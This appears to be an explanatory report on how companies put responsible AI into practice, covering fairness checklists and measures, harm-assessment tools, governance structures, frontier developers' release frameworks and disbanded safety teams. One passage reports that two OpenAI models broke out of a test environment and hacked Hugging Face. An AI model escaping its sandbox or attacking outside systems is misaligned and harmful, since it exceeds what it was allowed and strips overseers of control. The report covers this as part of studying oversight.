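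The researchers followed only three of the actions in detail, for eight weeks, and chose them to illustrate the different reactions. The success of those three is weak evidence of how many of the 14 requirements the company will meet. The startup also had favourable conditions, including existing certificates and leaders who volunteered their time. The study is good evidence that a small team can turn legal text into finished work, but a company with reluctant managers might get much less from the same 90 minutes.

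### Guidance that is too general to use

Even after the governance officer had simplified the law, one participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". Practitioners elsewhere have the same trouble with company policies and published guidelines. Deng and colleagues found that more than 100 of the 161 papers in their review describe responsible AI guidance or tools as too abstract for real development work. They cite a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, whose organisations struggled to apply guidelines from large technology companies because the guidelines were not matched to particular stages of development.

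More than 120 of the papers describe gaps in expertise, including among people whose job is responsible AI. Vague rules and gaps in expertise make each other worse, since it takes an expert to interpret a vague rule.

These are counts of papers, so they don't measure what share of companies has either problem. Researchers who ask about difficulties also tend to hear about them. Still, the complaint about abstract guidance appears in both the earliest papers and those from 2025, which suggests that six years of new guidelines have not solved the problem.

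Teams also put some principles into practice more readily than others. In *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*, 25 software practitioners said they often worked on fairness, inclusiveness and reliability, but less on transparency and accountability. This is roughly what one would expect if developers elsewhere, like those at the startup, prefer work that visibly improves the product.

### Adapting checklists and documentation

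Checklists can make guidance more specific, but other industries have had mixed results with them. Aircraft manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or bundled items, and misuse of the lists led to several crashes in the 1980s. Surgeons refused to use theirs at first.

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) drew on this history when they designed an AI fairness checklist with the kind of people who would have to use it. Through interviews and workshops, 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies helped shape the checklist. The practitioners wanted it to fit their normal work, so the researchers arranged it by stage, from first idea to changes after launch, and looked for "pause points" where teams already stopped to take stock.

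The practitioners also worried that teams would game any fixed target, so the researchers left out pass marks and told teams to define their own fairness criteria. This was reasonable, but each team still has to decide how large a gap between groups is too large.

Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, returned to the same checklist and asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt it to their own projects. This took more work than the phrase "customise as needed" suggests, because practitioners had to remove irrelevant items, add rules from their own field, such as American health privacy law, and fit the result into their existing tools. One practitioner liked an item about whom a system gives power to or takes power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

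Someone has to answer that question for each item. For example, one item on the checklist is to examine the assumptions behind the data. For a hiring filter, a product manager might ask a data scientist to compare recruiters' ratings with how the people hired later performed, and report back before the team chooses what the model will predict. The data scientist can finish this task, but the manager has to know enough about hiring to think of it, and it deals with only one of the assumptions in the data.

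The practitioners mostly expected product or project managers to do the adapting, but were much less sure who would decide whether an item was complete. One wanted to add fairness to the company's existing privacy review, because colleagues were tired of reviews. That would save time, though Madaio and colleagues note that fairness could be overlooked among the privacy questions.

Adapting the list can be useful in itself. One practitioner described a team that discussed race and gender at the start of a project and agreed that it needed this data to measure the model's effects on different groups. When colleagues later asked why the data was there, the team could refer to that decision. But only four of the 13 practitioners had used a fairness or ethics checklist before, so most were describing what they would do. Neither study measured whether the checklist made any product fairer, and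 in both, the researchers were collecting opinions on their own checklist.

Documentation needs adapting too. Many companies now use model cards, short descriptions of what a model is for and how well it works, and datasheets, which do the same for data. The 2024 checklist study describes a team that used a template to document one dataset, then modified it for another that seemed similar but turned out to need sections the earlier version lacked.

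Good documentation records reasons as well as results. Deng and colleagues describe a field study in which teams had not recorded how they chose a model's inputs and performance measures, and later found the model's results ambiguous and hard to explain. Deng and colleagues also report that practitioners struggle to keep documents current when models change quickly, as the startup developers did with their diagrams.

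### Two fairness measures that disagree

Fairness toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, are software packages that calculate how a model treats different groups. Few practitioners in studies from before 2022 knew of these toolkits, but many now use them at work. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) asked practitioners to think aloud while learning to use them. It concluded that toolkits should do more to help people apply the results to their own situation and explain them to colleagues.

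Without that help, a correct calculation can mislead. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often don't understand the difference between two common measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares the share of all applicants in each group who pass, while equal opportunity compares the share of *qualified* applicants in each group who pass.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring filter gives these results:

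| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 60 |
| Applicants who pass | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 36 | 36 |
| Disparate impact: share of all applicants who pass | 40% | 40% |
| Equal opportunity: share of qualified applicants who pass | 90% | 60% |

The filter is perfectly fair by the first measure but has a gap of 30 percentage points by the second, because it rejects 24 qualified women and only four qualified men.

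The team could adjust the filter so that 90% of qualified women pass as well, which raises their number from 36 to 54. If the same four unqualified women still pass, the total is 58 women and 40 men, and the first measure now shows a gap of 18 points.

The conflict arises because the groups contain different shares of qualified people. A group's overall pass rate depends on what share of its members are qualified, how often qualified members pass, and how often unqualified members pass. If qualified people pass at the same rate in each group, the overall rates can match only if unqualified people pass at different rates. Here the team would have to pass 18 more unqualified men, which would satisfy both measures but make the filter worse at screening out unqualified people.

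A toolkit can report all of these numbers correctly, but it can't tell the team which measure suits the purpose.

A toolkit also can't determine who is really qualified. Suppose the team relies on recruiters' ratings, and the recruiters recognised only 40 of the 60 qualified women. If the original filter learned from those ratings, the 36 qualified women it passed might all be among those 40. The toolkit would then report that 90% of qualified women pass, the same as for men. Because both measures would show no gap, the team would have no reason to question the ratings, which is the only way to discover that the filter is still rejecting 24 qualified women.

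### Learning on the job

Practitioners need different training depending on their role. Deng and colleagues found that engineers and data scientists often struggle to explain a fairness test to managers or compliance staff, while people trained in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a policy into instructions for engineers. A course on fairness formulas would help engineers and data scientists choose a measure, but not explain their choice.

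Some people end up translating between these groups. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), which drew on 23 practitioners at 17 companies, calls this "bridging work". Colleagues often overlook this work, and it can lead to burnout. At the startup, the governance officer had done most of it alone until the workshop.

Universities can teach some of what is missing, but companies' products and rules change too quickly for a degree to cover everything. Many practitioners learn at work from mentors, peers and informal groups, and researchers often recommend that companies support this and provide regular training. The evidence that people need training is much stronger than the evidence for any particular kind, since only two of the 161 papers used controlled experiments.

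*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* compares practitioners who assessed possible harms using "sticky stories", memorable accounts of how AI can hurt people, with a baseline group who worked without them. In the baseline group, practitioners who saw responsible AI as a compliance chore generally kept that attitude and listed only superficial harms. One asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" Some who had the stories began to connect them to gaps in their own work and name steps they intended to take, though such intentions can fade once a deadline arrives. Those who started with only a vague idea of responsible AI also seemed to learn more from the stories, but the researchers say the sample was too small for statistical claims.

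### Farsight, a tool designed with practitioners

Another way to deal with missing expertise is to build some of it into the tools people already use. In Deng and colleagues' review, 19 papers propose something made for a particular stage, field or kind of AI, and researchers designed many of these with practitioners. One is an impact assessment template that developers and compliance specialists helped create. Another, *Farsight* (2024), is for people writing prompts, the instructions that turn a general language model into a specific application.

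Ten practitioners helped to design Farsight, a tool that warns prompt writers about possible harms. Six of them had no expertise in responsible AI and had not previously thought about harms while writing prompts. Farsight therefore appears beside the prompt, so nobody has to open a separate document. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and shows a stronger warning when it finds many similar ones. Users can then read the reports and see possible uses and harms generated by a language model. In the full version, they can also build a diagram of who might use the application, who else it could affect and how, correcting the model's suggestions as they go.

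The warning level might miss a dangerous application that resembles no earlier news story. The generated suggestions can partly make up for this. When participants tested Farsight on a prompt for detecting toxic text, it sometimes suggested that a company might use the detector to screen job applicants, which most of them had not considered. One participant then pointed out that the detector could wrongly reject people from under-represented groups.

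The test involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each first spent up to ten minutes, without help, listing possible harms from an email summariser. They then worked on the toxicity detector with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version without the diagram, or a written guide based on existing resources. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, they all listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

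People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms on the final task than on the first. Those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. The diagram therefore did not help people think of more harms by themselves, although more of those who had used it considered people affected indirectly. With all three aids, more people started from how someone would use the product and not just from how the model could fail.

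This is better evidence than a survey of whether people liked the tool, because participants had to do the last task without it. But they did it in the same session, so the test can't show whether the habit lasted beyond it. The researchers also didn't follow any real product to see whether its makers changed it.

Participants listed more harms but showed no better judgement about which ones mattered. Seven raters, who did not know which aid the participants had used, scored the harms for likelihood and severity and found no significant change in either. The raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A product team with a longer list of harms could easily disagree in the same way about which ones to fix before launch.

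## Central teams, embedded champions and review boards

A product team that can't agree on which harms to fix first needs advisers and someone with the authority to decide. Companies arrange this in four main ways, and large ones often combine them.

A central team is a company-wide group that sets responsible AI rules, gives expert advice and often runs reviews. Some companies also put specialists inside a product group to work only on its products. A champion is a member of a product group whom the company formally assigns to help colleagues follow the rules, usually alongside another job. A review board is a committee that decides hard cases. Companies may call it an algorithm review board, an ethics committee or a council.

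| | Central team | Specialists in a product group | Champions | Review board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | A company-wide office | The product group | The product group, usually for another job | Several departments; some boards consist of company directors |
| What they know | The rules, the law and cases from across the company | The product, plus a speciality such as fairness testing | The product and the people building it | A mixture of law, policy and engineering, but seldom the product's details |
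| What they can require | Anything from nothing to a halt, depending on company policy | Usually little, so they persuade | Usually a better impact assessment | Changes, a delay or a refusal, if its decisions bind the company |
| Whom they answer to | Senior executives or the board of directors | The product group's managers | Their ordinary manager | The chief executive or the board of directors |
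| How it tends to fail | It hears about products late, or colleagues leave the problem to it | A manager with a deadline overrules them | The main job takes over, or they avoid blocking a colleague | It sees only the cases that staff send it, or executives ignore its advice |

Suppose engineers are training a hiring filter on recruiters' ratings. A central team would know discrimination law but might never learn where the ratings came from. A specialist who sits with the engineers is more likely to find out, but has less power to delay the launch.

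Responsible AI jobs vary widely. Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job advertisements and interviewed 14 practitioners. They found seven occupations, including engineers who build monitoring tools, data scientists who test models for fairness and policy analysts who interpret rules. They note that often only large technology companies can afford such staff. Smaller firms use public guidance or hire consultants, and a startup may have one governance officer doing all seven jobs.

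### Microsoft's council, division leads and champions

Microsoft uses several of these arrangements at once. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of how its IT organisation builds AI tools for employees, the Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules and reports to the board of directors. Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott and President Brad Smith lead a Responsible AI Council, which brings together research, policy and engineering and gives strategic direction and executive backing. The Office of Responsible AI runs the reviews of sensitive cases, so the council is not quite a review board.

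Each division has a corporate vice president and a division lead, who connect it to the council. Each organisation within a division has one or more lead champions in charge of its other champions. Champions answer colleagues' questions and review their impact assessments. Engineers have to name a champion when they register a new AI system, so the champion can get involved while the system is still being designed.

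Microsoft's IT organisation had more than 80 AI projects under way when the company published this account. One was an agent that tells employees the day's menus at the campus restaurants. A champion who knows how often the menus change is probably a better first reviewer than a lawyer at head office. The champion might realise, for example, that someone with a food allergy could rely on an out-of-date answer.

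But champions work in the divisions whose products they review, and may have to ask a close colleague to miss a deadline. In principle, they can escalate unresolved concerns through the lead champion, the division lead and the vice president. Microsoft doesn't describe how any dispute was settled this way. It also doesn't say how many champions there are, how much working time they get for the role or whether they can refuse approval on their own.

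Microsoft chose "early adopters and enthusiasts" as champions. They probably know the technology well, but their enthusiasm may make them less willing to hold it back.

Microsoft's managers say teams now see the reviews as help from a trusted partner, and that the process prevents delayed releases. The company quotes only managers, and none of them criticises the process. Engineers whose projects were held up waiting for a champion might view it less favourably.

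### Arguments for and against centralising

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, half of the 12 specialists who responded agreed or strongly agreed that companies should centralise the management of responsible AI in one function.

David Hardoon, of Aboitiz Data Innovation and Union Bank of the Philippines, argued that a central function produces common standards, economies of scale and lower coordination costs. Other supporters wanted product teams to have an expert to consult and everyone to know who was accountable.

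Paula Goldman of Salesforce, who neither agreed nor disagreed with the proposition, gave perhaps the best argument for some central oversight. Engineering, security and legal staff each handle part of the work, and problems arise when they work independently. For example, lawyers could approve a hiring filter's selection rates and security staff could approve its data storage, while nobody noticed that recruiters were treating a rough ranking as a final decision.

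Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralising. Sonna argued that sending every project through the same controls is a disadvantage for complex projects, and that responsible development should involve everyone in the chain, each according to their expertise. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore accepted that strategy may come from top executives but argued that human control and transparency depend on the people who deploy the system.

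A product team makes many small choices about data, features and defaults that no central reviewer will ever see. If the engineers think responsibility belongs to another department, even a good reviewer can catch only some of the resulting problems.

In their written answers, 11 of the 12 panellists favoured central standards and accountability, with day-to-day responsibility in the product groups. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what happens when the central team and a product team disagree. The *Review* advises companies to define the central team's decision rights, because otherwise the team will have responsibility without authority. It also warns that a team covering every use of AI in a company can become a bottleneck, while one covering only recognised AI projects will miss risks elsewhere.

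Intel's arrangement is close to the mix most panellists wanted. Its cross-departmental council reviews AI projects throughout their life, and trains and advises the teams that build them. Elizabeth Anne Watkins of Intel Labs recommended adding a strong network of champions. At Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company, a central function helps business units appoint and train champions and supports an AI ethics committee, according to Richard Benjamins.

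These are opinions from people in the field, several of whom lead responsible AI work at their own companies and so have a reason to favor such teams. Neither Watkins nor Benjamins gave figures for how often a board had changed or stopped a project.

### How ethics staff negotiate with product teams

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, studied the effect of this work on products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that mainly sell to businesses. Eighteen worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees.

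One interviewee's team had its own product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find product teams willing to work with it. Those who agreed were often people with a personal interest in fairness and some spare time, and relying on such volunteers is a poor way to find the riskiest products. Another team couldn't get test access that matched what customers would use, so it had to write scripts to scrape data from the product.

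At some companies, ethics staff began with optional release reviews and went "banging on virtual doors" to get colleagues to take part. With leaders' support, the reviews eventually became compulsory. Product teams then expected questions about harm and had to think about them in advance. Senior leaders sometimes read the review documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its best results.

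Even at a company with established rules and release procedures, an applied scientist joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement rarely disrupts a product team's work, but a fix can delay a launch or remove a feature. One team managed to add a fairness metric to its company's system for comparing product versions, so engineers would see it beside the business figures. An interviewee said that getting the metric included did not guarantee "having people take action on it."

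In one negotiation over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team considered that feature exciting and easy to sell, and refused to restrict it. After some argument, it accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice about other parts of the system, which made the product safer but didn't address the ethics team's main concern.

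Product teams also preferred quick fixes. Before demonstrations of some major new products, one company introduced a blocked-word list that broke other systems. Interviewees working on generative AI at different companies said their companies had known about some of the problems that made the news after release but hadn't prioritized them.

Ethics staff had three arguments that often worked:

- **The law requires it.** This was the most effective. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of executive disagreement.
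- **It makes the product better.** A model that invents facts or insults people is harder to sell, so the two teams want the same thing.
- **There is a crisis.** During elections, unrest or bad publicity, ethics staff briefly got far more freedom to change products, and some of those changes lasted.

Teams rarely fixed problems that fit none of these arguments. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no near-term legal risk and a fix would seriously hurt the product's results, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Teams also neglected small groups of users, since helping them would do little to meet the teams' main targets. Some interviewees complained that legal compliance had taken staff away from explaining AI decisions to users and giving users more control.

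Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version a company thinks worth releasing. Engineers building a hiring filter would probably look into a gap between men's and women's pass rates, because employers can be sued over it. They would be less likely to spend time on explaining rejections to applicants, unless a law required it.

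The argument from product quality can even favor the wrong decision. At one social media company, leaders wanted to show users less civic and political content of every kind, to keep the platform entertaining. An integrity team objected that some of it had real social value, which a metric for user enjoyment would not have captured.

These accounts come from only one side of the negotiations. A product manager might reply that the ethics team asked for fixes no customer would want, or didn't understand the system. Many interviewees partly agreed, and thought their job was to supply information while product managers made the final trade-offs. The study is therefore better evidence about who has power than about who was right. It also dates from 2023, before the EU passed its AI Act, so ethics staff may now be able to use the legal argument more often.

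### Whether specialists let everyone else off

A specialist team may also give colleagues a reason to stop paying attention to the issues it handles. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) offer a useful test of this in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, because disability falls between the responsibilities of two kinds of specialist. They interviewed 25 people who worked on generative AI at one large technology company, including data scientists, safety analysts and product managers. They don't name the company, but all six researchers worked there and five list Google as their affiliation.

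The company had separate rules for accessibility and for responsible AI. Product teams usually checked their own work against the accessibility rules, which were detailed and covered matters such as captions. A central team usually reviewed products against the responsible AI rules, which were more general and kept changing.

One interviewee testing an image generator found that it drew every disabled person as an angry old man in a wheelchair. The accessibility rules were little help because they covered buttons and menus. The responsible AI reviewers looked for stereotypes, but mostly those about race and gender. One safety analyst said that disability "was never a focus area". Another pointed out accessibility problems when they seemed especially obvious, but had no clear rule for which ones should block a launch. That analyst's team had not asked for certain products to work with screen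 readers, which read text aloud for blind people.

Ownership was just as unclear between product teams. When a voice product had accessibility problems, the hardware and software teams each said the other should fix them, and a manager compared the problem to a "hot potato". The same manager found that nobody on a new AI product was responsible for accessibility, and did the job unofficially for six months until the company created a role for it.

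Specialists sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same feature. One team wanted to let blind users ask questions about images, with a safety filter to block sexual content. A safety analyst who also had accessibility experience objected that sighted users could see the same images, so the filter would deny blind users equal access. Neither the safety rules nor the accessibility rules specified which principle should take priority.

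This only partly supports the worry about specialist teams. People did treat accessibility as somebody else's job, but losing the specialists did not make them take responsibility for it. Several had looked for a specialist and couldn't find one, because reorganisations and layoffs had moved or removed the people they used to ask. A product manager with more than ten years at the company remembered a central team with office hours, since replaced by templates and self-service tools.

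Unclear boundaries between teams seem to be a larger cause than the existence of specialists. A company could address some of this by naming one person for each product who must find an owner for every serious problem, even when the fix belongs to another team.

The study can't show how a company without specialists would have done, since it covered only one company. The researchers usually spoke to one person from each team, so they couldn't check one account of a dispute against another. They also advertised the study partly through accessibility discussion groups, which probably attracted people who already thought the company should do more.

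### Who can stop a release at a frontier developer

Unclear ownership matters more when a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do before releasing such models. The important distinction is between advice that executives may reject and a veto they can't overrule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two main danger levels. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

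Three groups share the decision:

| Group | Who belongs to it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI staff | Review the evidence and recommend safeguards |
| OpenAI leadership | Senior executives | Approve or reject the recommendations |
| Safety and Security Committee | Members of the board of directors | Oversee the decisions and delay a launch |

The Safety Advisory Group can recommend that OpenAI hold back a model but can't require it to. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, OpenAI's framework doesn't identify the group's members. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how independent the members are of the people building the models.

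OpenAI's board committee has the power to delay model releases. The company announced this authority in September 2024, according to Peters in *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and chief executive Sam Altman is no longer a member. But company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests, so its power depends partly on how complete those briefings are.

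The framework slowed OpenAI's work on its Astra model. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, as the framework requires, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed development until the right safeguards were ready. Later that month it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

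On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of the company's models to do so, and described the stronger safeguards this required. Pausing the largest planned training run is expensive, so the rules clearly affected what engineers did. The public record doesn't show whether the Safety Advisory Group forced the pause or executives would have slowed down anyway.

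The Astra pause also followed a case in which critics thought OpenAI had been too slow. In July, two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that outside experts thought these models may already have reached a level at which OpenAI's policy required a temporary pause in development. Even a strict rule can be weak if the company bound by it also decides when it applies.

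Anthropic has relied more on a promise about its own conduct. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that later versions kept these commitments until Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

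A promise to pause still needs someone to decide that the safeguards are inadequate. Under the versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force during 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision together, so a junior safety researcher could warn them but not stop them. The current version (2026) took effect on 8 July and has rules for risk reports and their review by outside experts. Outside review makes a weak argument harder to hide, but the reviewers have a veto only if the company must wait for their approval.

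### Teams that companies dissolved or dispersed

A company can also remove the people who give the advice. Ahlawat and colleagues included people who had left the field within the past three years, partly because layoffs and upheaval were common. Several of their interviewees lost their jobs before or after the interviews. One said that the work of such teams "really can be wiped out overnight".

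Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk defended the wider job cuts by saying that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The team had published tests of Twitter's own systems, including a photo-cropping tool, so the public also lost a source of evidence about how those systems behaved.

Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, during large job cuts, but kept the Office of Responsible AI. The company said it remained committed to the work and pointed to its other responsible AI staff. Former employees told the newsletter *Platformer* that their team had helped product designers apply the office's principles. If so, the layoffs left Microsoft with fewer people to help engineers use the rules that the office wrote.

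Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI work, saying this would bring them closer to product development. The move might well have given them more influence over design, but it also made them part of the organisation whose work they had been examining.

OpenAI similarly said it was integrating the work into its wider research when it dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. The team had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led it, had just resigned and wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products. That August another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized". Kokotajlo attributed this partly to the departure of three safety-minded directors from the board in November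 2023, but said he had no inside knowledge of what happened there.

In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, moved the members to other roles and made the team's leader "chief futurist", as Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. In July it merged safety and research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

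The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

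Despite the denial, both accounts describe senior staff who each look after one kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as a "deeper integration" of research, safety and security with model development, according to Calcalist. Much of the disagreement is about whether a shared manager can do the same job as a shared team.

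Many of the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed struggled because they were too far from the product, which gives Brockman's argument some support. But integration can leave a safety researcher reporting to someone whose main goal is to finish the model. The benefit depends on whether the researcher can still take an objection to someone outside the team.

Outsiders know little about what happened to the work after most of these changes. OpenAI's Preparedness work is a partial exception, because the company published its assessment of Astra about a month after the reported reorganisation and still applied the framework's strictest category. So the assessments continued, but readers can't tell from the published result whether anyone inside OpenAI wanted a longer delay.

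## What leaders control: goals, budgets, incentives and final decisions

OpenAI's board committee can delay a model, but executives set the launch date, the budget and the teams' targets long before the committee sees it. Practitioners often call these decisions "leadership support", or complain that they don't get it. The phrase is too vague to check, because a chief executive could claim to support responsible AI by praising it in a speech or by paying for three more testers.

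### An engineer with ten days left

Suppose an engineer is testing a hiring filter ten working days before launch. She finds that it passes 90% of qualified men but only 60% of qualified women, and she suspects that the recruiters' ratings used to train the model are the cause. To check, she needs two hiring specialists to re-rate 2,000 old applications. She would then need to retrain and retest the model. All of this would take about three weeks. Otherwise, she can mention the gap in the release notes and launch on time.

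Leadership support has at least six parts that an employee or auditor could look for, and each would affect her choice:

| What leaders control | What to look for | How it affects the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | A budget for testing and repairs, with people assigned | She can get the applications re-rated without begging for funds |
| Time in the schedule | Weeks set aside for fixing what the tests find | The repair may fit before the launch date |
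| Goals | A fairness target beside the revenue and launch targets | Launching with the gap now means missing a target |
| Promotion criteria | Written criteria, and people promoted under them | Finding the gap helps her career, even if the launch is late |
| A named person answerable for harm | A name on the release record | She knows whom to tell, and that person must accept or refuse the risk |
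| Willingness to delay | Launches that leaders have actually postponed | She can expect a frank report to make a difference |

Money and time usually came through product managers at the companies studied in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff. If nobody had budgeted for relabelling a dataset, ethics staff tried to persuade the product team to pay for it out of project funds. Product teams were seldom hostile, but one interviewee remembered their typical answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch". Leaders had set the launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations.

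Many of these companies set goals using a "North Star" metric, a headline number such as monthly users, with smaller targets for each team. One ethics worker had been advised early on that getting the chief executive to adopt such a metric for ethics or fairness "would have just changed everything". But someone has to choose the number, and when another interviewee recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked whether to aim for 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. A target for equal overall pass rates could also hide the gap in the hiring filter.

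Promotion criteria often favour launching products. "We're rewarded for shipping the model," one practitioner says in *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*. The article, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives. It describes a Nordic energy company that added "impact awareness" to performance reviews for its AI and data teams, so data scientists get credit for working on fairness audits or raising ethical trade-offs. A European telecoms firm created an award for teams that make hard ethical decisions, such as shelving a promising model because it was unfair. The review criterion is probably the stronger incentive, because everyone gets a review and few people win an award. The article doesn't say whether either scheme changed any products.

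Some companies name a person on each important project to identify ethical risks and report them upwards. "If it's everyone's job, it's no one's job," said the AI governance lead at a financial services firm that does this. Corporate leaders disagree about who is accountable for AI strategy. In a survey by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer in February and March 2026, 32% chose the top executives as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level just below the top and 17% the heads of functions such as legal or finance (Fortune, 2026). The survey asked about strategy, not harm, but an engineer would have trouble finding the right person to tell about a risk where accountability is this unclear. Reorganisations make it harder. One intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months.

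Leaders may accept a short delay even if they would refuse an open-ended one. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) describes a practitioner who persuades teams to postpone a launch by a fixed number of weeks, during which they must show that they are working on the problem. Teams like having a definite end date. But they only have to show effort, so if re-rating the applications took five weeks instead of three, the filter could still launch with the gap.

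By the time the engineer runs her test, most of the six parts are already settled. Leaders can't rewrite the promotion criteria in ten days, and more money won't get three weeks of work done before the launch. But a senior person who is answerable for the harm and willing to postpone the launch can still help.

### Low priority, few staff and little time

More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe responsible AI as a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in both the earliest papers, from 2019, and those from 2025. This is a count of papers, not companies, and giving responsible AI a lower priority isn't necessarily wrong, since any company will employ more people to build products than to check them.

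Many studies describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed. They particularly lack designers, policy specialists and people who work with users, and those in these roles often have little job security. Companies assign engineers and data scientists to model development first, which leaves few to test for fairness. Even managers who work on responsible AI often put new staff into product development.

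Product teams also tend to set the testers' timetable and budget. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they could do only surface-level checks for bias, although they knew how to do deeper ones. With ten days left, the engineer in the example has time to calculate the pass rates but not to find out why they differ.

These shortages can make themselves worse. Some practitioners said their colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose work with better resources, which leaves more work for those who remain. Others feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. The newest studies report more dedicated jobs, but practitioners still describe responsible AI as having far fewer staff than core development.

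Startups have the same problems and less money. In a 2021 study that Deng and colleagues cite, people at small companies agreed that they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive made this hard to do. The startup that turned the EU AI Act into engineering tasks was unusually willing to do this work, but even it would pay for only a 90-minute workshop.

An employee of a small hiring company told Wang and colleagues that startups have more freedom when they aren't trying to raise money, because they have fewer investors to please. That company and a small healthcare firm had used outside grants to pay for longer fairness projects. In a large company, an executive who cares about responsible AI may still have to win over several others, but in a small one with united leaders, one person's wishes can be enough. A founder can delay the hiring filter, for example, if the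 company can afford to wait for the revenue.

### What has changed since 2019

In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations about what helped and hindered responsible AI work inside companies. Twenty-one of the interviewees were in the United States. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

Most of the practitioners said their companies acted only under outside pressure. Some had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. They also had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or revenue, although these measures often didn't suit it. Volunteers struggled to explain the work in their performance reviews.

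A few interviewees had better conditions, such as reviews of AI systems before problems arose, an agreed way to raise concerns with management, and credit for teaching colleagues. But some new processes hindered them. For example, some companies rewarded complex technical solutions even when a product didn't need them, so an engineer with a simple fix might get little credit.

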